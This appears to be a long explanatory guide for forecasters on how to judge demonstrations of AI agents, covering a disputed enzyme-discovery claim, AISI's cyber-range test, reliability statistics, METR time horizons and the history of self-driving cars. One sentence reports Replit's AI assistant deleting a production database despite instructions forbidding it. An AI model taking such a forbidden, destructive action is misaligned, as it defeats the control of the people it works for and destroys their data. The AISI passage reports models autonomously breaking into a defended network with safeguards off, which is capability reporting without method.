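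### Ask how much people steered

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says this took "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The system, which Anthropic named ART, combines an enzyme of a known type, a partner gene and a long array of repeated DNA. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what ART does.

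Anthropic's descriptions of the human role vary. The announcement limited it to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compared these statements with the technical report, which describes two phases. In the first, agents searched without human intervention and wrote reports for human reviewers. In the second, the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

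Before the search began, people also chose the family of enzymes to examine, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The agents then worked inside a harness, which is the software, tools, tests and instructions that people build around a model so that it can act as an agent. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts as evidence that Claude noticed the unusual repeats by reading the DNA sequences directly.

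Within four days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. His team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. Team members had also shared unpublished work with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of ART. Mestre later told CNN that he was not alleging deliberate copying, but thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the word "autonomous" implies.

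Other biologists were divided. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems were good at "grunt work" under expert direction, and noted that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the change was real, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. Some critics thought the task was easy. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a post by one biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

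How the agents came to notice ART matters more to a forecaster than who found it first. If Mestre's drafts had reached the training data, the model might have recalled the pattern, and the finding would be weak evidence that agents can spot new ones. There is no public evidence that this happened, and only Anthropic can search its training data to check. If the agents and the Copenhagen team found it independently, the result is less novel than Anthropic believed, but it is still good evidence that agents can pick out something specialists consider worth years of study. The Erdős problems that OpenAI staff announced as solved in October 2025 are a clearer case of old results being mistaken for new ones. The complete prompt and session logs would show how much the scientists had steered the search.

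### Which older questions still help

Researchers complained about demonstrations long before language models. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1974 that much work in the field had the "Look, Ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something no computer had done before and publish a paper saying so, often without a coherent account of how the program worked. One of his examples was a newsletter that printed the moves of games between chess programs, as if the programs themselves couldn't be inspected. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move.

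In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave readers six questions to ask about any claimed advance. In paraphrase:

1. What did the system actually do, once the rhetoric is gone?
2. How general is the result?
3. Can outsiders try the system on their own examples?
4. If it beats humans, which humans, and by how much?
5. How far does this success take us towards genuine AI?
6. How robust is the system, and would it work on other data without a lot of retraining?

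A question about how a demonstration was produced is useful only if strong and weak demonstrations tend to get different answers. Asking what the system actually did has held up best by that standard. The answer distinguishes a model that interpreted video of a hand from one that was given three pictures and a hint, and a robot that tended bar autonomously from one controlled by a human operator.

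Outside trials are almost as good, and they exposed the problems at Sakana and Cursor within days. Marcus and Davis advised readers to be very sceptical when no such trial is available, but that is now a little too strict. Few outsiders could repeat the Fermat run, yet anyone with Lean can check the finished proof. Such a check makes access to the system less important for judging whether it succeeded once, though outsiders still need access to judge how often it would succeed again.

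It is also still useful to ask which humans the agent was compared with. METR's contractors were far slower than its own maintainers, so the same agent could be faster than one group and slower than the other. Asking whether the agent was retrained for a new task has become less informative, because a general-purpose model can move between many tasks without retraining. It is now better to ask how much of the harness people had to rebuild. Asking how far the agent is from genuine AI hardly helps distinguish one demonstration from another, since most people answer from the views they already held.

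McCarthy's demand for a mechanism has become less useful for a different reason. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers, so good and bad demonstrations both fail this test. But partial explanations are becoming possible. Yoon and colleagues traced Claude's reaction to the DNA to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences, which is closer to what McCarthy wanted than a success with no explanation.

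### A report that answers most of these questions

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of a cyber test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models were given a fixed goal in advance and worked without human help.

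AISI reported every run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which makes the other two results more informative because it suggests that the network was not simply easy to break into.

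AISI also published the median cost and time, which *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports as $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. News coverage can still mislead readers. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a time about a third of that model's median.

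AISI discussed the limitations at length in its report. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to an attack. One standard defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network that gave the models a better starting position than it intended. On the other hand, a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results.

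With these details, a forecaster can state the claim precisely: recent models can reliably break into this network, from this starting position, when nobody is defending it. They can then decide how much each difference from a real company matters. Readers still have to trust AISI's account of its own test, and a security institute may have its own reasons to take dangerous capabilities seriously. But AISI does not sell the models, and unlike Tesla, which did not disclose the fence, it disclosed a setup error that weakened its own result.

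### When information is missing

Presenters often leave out how many attempts they made, what the work cost and how much human help the agent had. Those with good figures have more reason to publish them, so leaving them out is evidence that the figures are less favorable.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability to the claim that an agent succeeds at least half the time. The forecaster thinks presenters would state the success rate with a probability of 50% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The probability that they omit it is then 50% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. If they do omit it, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and the forecast falls from 50% to 38%.

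Economic theory offers an argument for judging omissions much more harshly. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately that if sellers can disclose quality truthfully and at no cost, the best will do so, then the next best, and so on until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. Buyers should therefore assume the worst about any seller who says nothing. AI companies do not fit these conditions well, because they may keep costs secret from competitors, publish in a hurry, or never have counted the failures. Mild suspicion is about right in general, and it should be stronger when a company omits success rates it usually publishes.

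The omissions also tend to occur together. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 0.63 for each piece of missing information (attempts, cost and human help) would cut them to a quarter, even though a single decision to write a short blog post may explain all three omissions.

Waiting is often the better response, because outsiders tend to find problems quickly when they have something to examine:

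| Demonstration | What outsiders could examine | Who raised the problem | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla video, 2016 | The video alone, until a lawsuit | A Tesla engineer, under oath | Over six years |
| Gemini video, 2023 | Google's write-up and its answers to a reporter | A Bloomberg columnist | About two days |
| Optimus robots, 2024 | The robots and the staff at the event | A guest | The same night |
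| AI CUDA Engineer, 2025 | Published code | Users on X | Within a week |
| Cursor's browser, 2026 | Published code | A developer | Two days |
| ART enzyme system, 2026 | The announcement and technical report | A biologist studying the same enzymes | Four days, still unresolved |

These times probably understate how long outside scrutiny takes, because they come from well-known cases in which somebody found a problem. The table could not include a staged demonstration that nobody exposed.

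Someone who updates a public forecast once a month loses almost nothing by waiting a week. They can write down two provisional figures, one to use if the demonstration is confirmed and one if it isn't, which makes it harder to explain away the result. Waiting is riskier for people who defend company networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments as soon as AISI published, and a firm that waited until someone had repeated the test without the setup error could be exposed for months.

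Waiting also helps only if someone outside the company eventually gets access. If the company keeps the model private and won't release code, data or logs, a forecaster may as well apply the discount for undisclosed details immediately.

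## Estimate how reliably the system works

A demonstration that passes these checks shows that the agent succeeded at least once. Any estimate of how often it would succeed again depends heavily on how many attempts the presenters made before they had a success to show.

### Count the attempts

Suppose an agent's success rate on some task is either 50% or 2%. If the presenters announce a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.02, or 25 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. A forecaster who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 96%.

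Now suppose the presenters made 100 attempts in private and showed one success. They would have had something to show unless every attempt failed. For an agent with success rate p and n attempts, the chance of that is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is almost exactly 1. With p = 0.02, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.867. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 / 0.867, or about 1.15 to 1, and the forecaster who began at 50% ends at 54%.

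| Private attempts | Chance of a success to show, if the rate is 50% | Chance if the rate is 2% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 33% | 3.0 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.15 |

Forecasters who don't know the number of attempts should average the probabilities of a success before taking the ratio. Suppose they think that one attempt and 100 attempts are equally likely. The probability of a success is then 0.75 at the higher rate (halfway between 0.50 and 1) and about 0.44 at the lower rate (halfway between 0.02 and 0.867), which gives a ratio of 1.7. An even chance that the success was picked from 100 attempts therefore removes most of the evidence. Averaging the two ratios, 25 and 1.15, would give 13, which is far too high.

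The calculation is easier when presenters report their failures, though the result may be unfavourable to them. If they stopped at the first success and it came on the fifth attempt, the probability of that record is p × (1 − p)⁴. This is 0.031 at a 50% success rate and 0.018 at a 2% rate, so the ratio is again 1.7. A first success on the sixth attempt slightly favours the 2% rate over the 50% rate, although a rate of about one in six would fit the record better than either.

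It also matters whether the hidden attempts were at the same task. If a company tried 100 different tasks once each and showed the only one that worked, its agent fails most tasks. The agent might still do that one task every time, but the company would have to repeat the task to find out.

### What an unbroken run of successes rules out

AISI avoided the selection problem in its cyber test by reporting every run, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in all 12. But a system can succeed in every one of a small number of runs and still have a high failure rate.

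To see how high, find the failure rate f at which n successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten successes in a row, f, the upper limit on the failure rate, is 0.26. An agent that fails 26% of the time would still succeed ten times in a row in about one series out of 20, so ten successes cannot rule out that failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Twelve successes lower the limit to 22%. For long runs of n successes, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

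An agent must succeed 299 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, and 2,995 times in a row to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. At AISI's median cost of $168 a run, those tests would cost roughly $50,000 and $500,000. Each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times as much testing as the one before. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software team, has said that the work needed to achieve each extra nine stays about the same.

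These limits are worst cases, and a forecaster usually also wants a best guess. After s successes in n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success next time as (s + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 92%, and a single announced success gives 67%. The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand, so a forecaster who has measurements of similar tasks should start from those instead.

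By the same arithmetic, showing that serious failures are rare can take a very large number of trials. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND Corporation study, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The US traffic death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If self-driving cars have that death rate, the probability of driving m miles without a death is e^(−1.09m / 100 million), which falls to 0.05 at m = 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

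*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had passed 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly the figure RAND gave ten years earlier, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Skorburg also reports that Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. This comparison is more reliable than any claim about deaths, because injuries are common enough to count over that distance.

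Neither a demonstration nor a few hundred test runs can measure how often an agent makes its rarest and worst mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If an agent does something like this once in 10,000 jobs, a company that tests it on 300 jobs before release has a 97% chance of never seeing it.

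### How reliability falls as tasks get longer

A 50% success rate is far too low for many uses. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% time horizon into one for a higher success rate. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measuring minutes by how long the task would take a person. Statisticians call this a *constant hazard*. Success then decays as a radioactive element does, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

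P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t / h)

Solving for the task length t at which an agent reaches a success rate s gives t = h × log₂(1/s), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it. For the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, this implies about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

The constant-hazard model explains why an agent can finish a day's work in a demonstration and still be too unreliable to leave alone for an hour. However, the 80% horizons METR measured are shorter than the model predicts. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists these figures alongside those of older models. A constant hazard would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For o3 it would give 30 minutes,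 and METR found 20.

In METR's data more generally, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model makes them only about three times shorter. Extending METR's own curve to higher success rates lowers the numbers further:

| Success rate | Task length with a constant hazard | Task length on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.5 to 6.8 hours |
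| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.6 to 3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 to 16 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, because nobody has good measurements at 99%. A few faulty tasks would make a rate that high impossible to measure, and faulty tasks are common. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

The constant-hazard model fits imperfectly partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some short tasks require a skill the agent lacks, and some long ones are routine throughout. Agents therefore fail more short tasks, and complete more long ones, than a single hazard rate would predict.

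The model also treats every mistake as fatal, although agents can fix some of their mistakes. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 5% of its working hours, and fixes none of them, has a half-life of 13.5 hours. If it fixes four out of five, only 1% of hours contain a mistake that ruins the result, and the half-life rises to 69 hours. Better tests could produce that improvement without any change to the underlying AI model. Ord noted that people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant hazard predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting themselves.

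The Fermat run is an extreme case. If each of its 29,500 intermediate theorems had an independent 99.9% chance of being right and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been about one in seven trillion. Because Lean checked them, mistakes delayed the proof instead of invalidating it. The success therefore shows how far agents can get when a computer catches every invalid step, but gives little indication of how often they make mistakes.

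The 80% horizon has been growing quickly. It reached three hours in April 2026, up from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025. METR changed its tasks between those dates, which raised the older scores, but even after a rough correction for this, the horizon doubled every three to four months.

### Run the same task again

An agent with an average success rate of 80% might succeed every time on four-fifths of its tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of success on every task. A manager could learn which tasks to give the first kind of agent, but would have to check everything the second kind produced.

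Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measured this difference by running each task five times. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require agents to browse the web, handle files and combine what they find. For each task, they took the success rate p over the five runs and calculated a consistency score:

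consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it. A task scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four out of five attempts, and only 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The researchers then averaged the scores over all tasks.

They found low consistency in every model, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Agents coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Demonstrations can hide this weakness, because presenters can keep rewording an instruction until it works, while customers will word it however they like.

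Rabanser and colleagues combined such measures into an overall reliability score and found only small gains over 24 months, even though accuracy had risen a great deal. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Some parts of reliability did improve noticeably: newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, such as charging the wrong amount. (The researchers kept rule-breaking out of the overall score so that good averages could not hide a rare disaster.)

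These findings seem to conflict with the rapid growth of METR's 80% horizon because the two studies measure different things. The Princeton score deliberately separates reliability from accuracy, so an agent that always fails gets the maximum score for consistency. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it four times in five becomes much more useful, but its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. The same change counts as progress on METR's measure. A forecaster who wants to know how often an agent will succeed needs both accuracy and consistency, and only accuracy rose much over the period.

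The Princeton study also used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no longer the best available by December 2026. Its results are good evidence that a more accurate agent isn't necessarily more consistent, but weaker evidence of how consistent current agents are.

A presenter needs only one successful run, while a customer expects something closer to success every time. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding on each run has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

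### Ask what counted as success

A success rate can also be too high because the test checks for less than the job requires. METR examined this in August 2025 with an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released that February. The agent attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. In 38% of runs, its code passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR staff then reviewed code from the agent and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. The agent had not written adequate tests or documentation, or the code was badly written.

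The agent's work was still useful. METR estimated that code that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken for the whole task. Forecasters could use this study to predict either time saved or jobs finished without help, but they should take very different numbers from it for each.

The study is old, and newer models write much better code, but the gap it found has a lasting cause. Developers have improved agents at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the result. As Newsroom America explained in its summary of METR's November results, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, it is easy to reward a model for passing a test suite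 but hard to reward it for writing code that a colleague will understand in a year.

### How firms use agents that fail

Firms can use agents long before the agents are reliable enough to work alone. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how firms did this in 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on the 86 survey responses that described systems in use or in a pilot.

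These systems were modest compared with demonstrations. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Almost 93% served people instead of other software, so somebody was usually there to notice a mistake. In 74%, teams relied mainly on human judgement to evaluate the agent's work. Teams said reliability was their hardest problem, and many had restricted what the agent could do to make it more reliable.

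Better models did not always help, because some teams had built their instructions and tests so closely around one model that a newer one broke them. One team kept old models running alongside new ones. Forecasters should allow time for teams to rework their instructions and tests before an improved model reaches customers.

Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates. They recruited largely through events and professional contacts, and collected the data between April and November 2025, when the leading models included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Firms whose agents had failed completely would not appear among the 86. That last bias probably strengthens the findings, since even the successful teams gave their agents little autonomy.

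How reliable an agent needs to be therefore depends on how long its work takes to check. If a person can recognise a good result in a minute, an agent that succeeds half the time is useful, because five attempts will produce at least one good result 97% of the time. If checking takes as long as doing the job, the same agent is nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

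### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmarks can only approximate ordinary work, so figures from inside AI companies are especially useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how often agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

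OpenAI published new figures in November, this time counting only tasks that agents completed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the comparison:

| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the models. Such a change could have raised the success rate, if researchers learned what agents do badly and stopped asking for it, or lowered it, if they came to trust agents and gave them harder work.

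OpenAI's researchers valued these agents highly even though the agents failed unaided at more than half of such tasks. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. A forecaster who waits for 99% reliability before predicting heavy use would have missed this demand. But OpenAI's researchers are unusual users, because they are experts at spotting an agent's errors and don't pay for its work themselves.

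### Why workplace horizons look so much shorter

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made this discrepancy central to his criticism of time-horizon charts. He compared benchmark-based horizons with horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's.

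In a more extreme comparison, he estimated a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's published percentages support a figure in this range. Fitting a curve like METR's through the two October success rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March rates give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. The 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the task lengths that OpenAI reported, but they are consistent with Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown very slowly. By the same calculation, though, the 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, so a forecaster who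 looked only at the 80% horizon would miss most of the improvement.

The 33-fold ratio is worth explaining, but the larger ratios are less convincing. Naam converted his 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale; METR did not measure it. METR's November report put the longest *50%* horizon of any public model at almost the same length, 27 hours. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best public models would have had 80% horizons of about 4.5 to 7 hours, and the ratio to OpenAI's internal figure would be between 22 and 34 rather than 133.

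One of the three reader objections Naam lists is that the Epoch index might be the wrong measure. This matters for the 133-fold figure, but METR's measurements lead to a ratio of around 30 without using the index.

Another possible explanation was that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the gap between the best model anywhere and the models those companies use. It can't explain the 33-fold ratio, because for that ratio Naam matched the benchmark estimate to the same models that produced the internal data.

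The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that no agent could do, because the request is unclear, the idea is wrong or the agent lacks access to a system. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common such requests are, but if they made up a fifth of the total, even a perfect agent could complete only 80%. Removing that fifth from OpenAI's October figures would lengthen the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 and shrink the 33-fold gap to about 12-fold.

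Whose time is being estimated could matter just as much. Benchmark times resemble those of METR's outside contractors, who were 5 to 18 times slower than its own maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for the company's experienced researchers, a job that METR would rate at ten hours might appear in OpenAI's data as one or two. This alone could explain a large part of the gap, although OpenAI has not said which kind of worker its estimates describe.

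The two measures also define success differently. METR scores the finished result of a well-specified task. In OpenAI's November data, an agent that needed one sentence of guidance does not count as finishing unaided. OpenAI's September report suggests that this rule excludes more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

Together these differences could explain most of the 33-fold gap, even if METR measured its tasks correctly. But a 27-hour horizon does not measure the length of job that a company can hand over, and Naam is right about that use. A forecaster estimating it should begin with OpenAI's rates, which already include unclear requests and missing access. METR's figures remain the better starting point for predicting what an agent can do on a well-specified task with a reliable check.

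Even OpenAI's rates describe single tasks, and a job involves more than its separate tasks. Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers who measured consistency, argues that agents will take over anything people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work in between, such as deciding what to ask for and whether the answer makes sense. He expects no sudden jump even when agents can do every specified task in most office jobs. His main precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. The precedent is recent, and agents may learn to do more of the work in between. For now, nobody has published a success rate for that work, so a high success rate on an occupation's tasks isn't enough to predict that the whole occupation will be automated.

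## What followed self-driving demonstrations

In 1995, a computer steered one car across most of the United States, and another car drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark. Waymo, now the largest robotaxi operator in the US, began selling rides with nobody at the wheel in 2020. This 25-year gap is a well-documented example of the lag between a demonstration and a service that people depend on, but the length of the lag varies greatly with which demonstration a forecaster counts from.

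### Two long drives in 1995

Ernst Dickmanns and his group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had been demonstrating vehicles that drove by computer vision since 1986. A page on their website, *T.2 Autonomous Ground Vehicles; external sites*, records a 1994 drive near Paris at up to 130 km/h, in public three-lane traffic with a guest on board. In November 1995, their car VaMP went from Munich to Odense, Denmark. According to the group's account of the trip, *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the car controlled its own steering and speed for more than 1,600 km and reached 180 km/h on an open stretch of autobahn.

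The same account also describes the human help the car needed. The longest stretch without an interruption was about 160 km. The car carried out more than 400 lane changes, but the safety driver triggered them because the car's cameras did not cover the road behind. At top speed, the driver also had to look out for distant obstacles. The group listed six improvements for its next system and considered error detection the most important. The system had to detect its own errors at every level, from picking out edges in an image to deciding what to do.

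In July of that year, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University had taken a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego, on a trip they called "No Hands Across America". *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) gives the figures along with Jochem's recollections. The computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, and the team had built the whole system in about four months for under $20,000.

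The computer only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*. They also had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, and when shadows or a low sun interfered with the camera, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). Pomerleau and Jochem then founded a company that sold a version of the software to warn commercial drivers when they drifted out of their lane.

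### The automated highway

Meanwhile, the US government was funding a different approach, the fully automated highway. A 1991 law called for a prototype, and the Department of Transportation set up a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors and Carnegie Mellon, to develop it.

In August 1997, the National Automated Highway System Consortium gave the public rides on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), concrete barriers separated the cars from other traffic, and engineers had embedded several thousand magnets in the road. Eight Buicks followed the magnets in single file, braking and changing lanes together. A month earlier, Arthur's *Automated highway puts computer in driving seat* (1997) had reported that the consortium meant to have its system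 running by 2002. In December 1997, the U.S. Department of Transportation indicated that it would withdraw the funding.

A shortage of money hastened the decision, but the review committee agreed with it for other reasons. The consortium estimated from its models that tightly spaced cars could raise a lane's capacity from about 2,200 vehicles an hour to as many as 11,000. The National Academies' *National Automated Highway System Research Program* points out that nobody had worked out where those cars would go when they left the highway for already congested streets. The committee also noted that the department had asked the consortium both to promote automated highways and to judge them objectively. It found that the consortium tended to emphasise favourable results.

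A forecaster who watched the Buicks could have learned that the control system worked on a prepared road. The ride provided almost no evidence about whether cities would give up lanes, who would pay for them or who would be liable for a crash, and these questions were a large part of why the programme ended.

### From the desert races to paid rides

Between 2004 and 2007, the US military research agency DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the 2004 desert course. Five finished in 2005, and Stanford's came first. In 2007, the vehicles had to drive among other traffic in a mock town, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. All three races took place on closed courses.

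Google started its own self-driving project in 2009, when about a dozen engineers fitted a Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025). Within about 18 months, the cars had driven ten chosen routes without human intervention. Dolgov joined the project at the start and is now Waymo's co-CEO. In a 2026 talk, he said a working demonstration is at most 1% of the work, according to a machine-written summary, Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*.

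Andrej Karpathy rode in one of these cars around Palo Alto in about 2014, before he joined Tesla. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "a perfect drive" and that he had thought at the time that the technology was very close.

Karpathy's perfect ride could hardly help him tell a promising prototype from a finished product. If the prototype completes 90% of such trips without trouble and the finished product completes 99.999%, a perfect ride is only about 1.1 times as likely in the finished product (a likelihood ratio of roughly 1 / 0.9).

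Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, opened its first driverless commercial service in Chandler, Arizona, in 2020. In a March 2026 interview with John Collison, Dolgov described Chandler as a place of medium to low complexity. Waymo took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to carrying riders from outside the company in four cities.

### The position in late 2026

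In the same interview, Dolgov said Waymo had about 3,000 cars, making half a million trips and driving more than four million miles a week. By 2 September, the service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them around San Francisco and Los Angeles. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

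California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the state's data for July to September. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides had fallen in July and August, after Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Almost 48% of the quarter's miles were driven with no passenger. Karpathy said in 2025 that the service was not yet economical, and the empty miles suggest that cost is still a problem.

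Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. In California, the company reported 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting even the lightest contact. Hubbard found that this was the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data.

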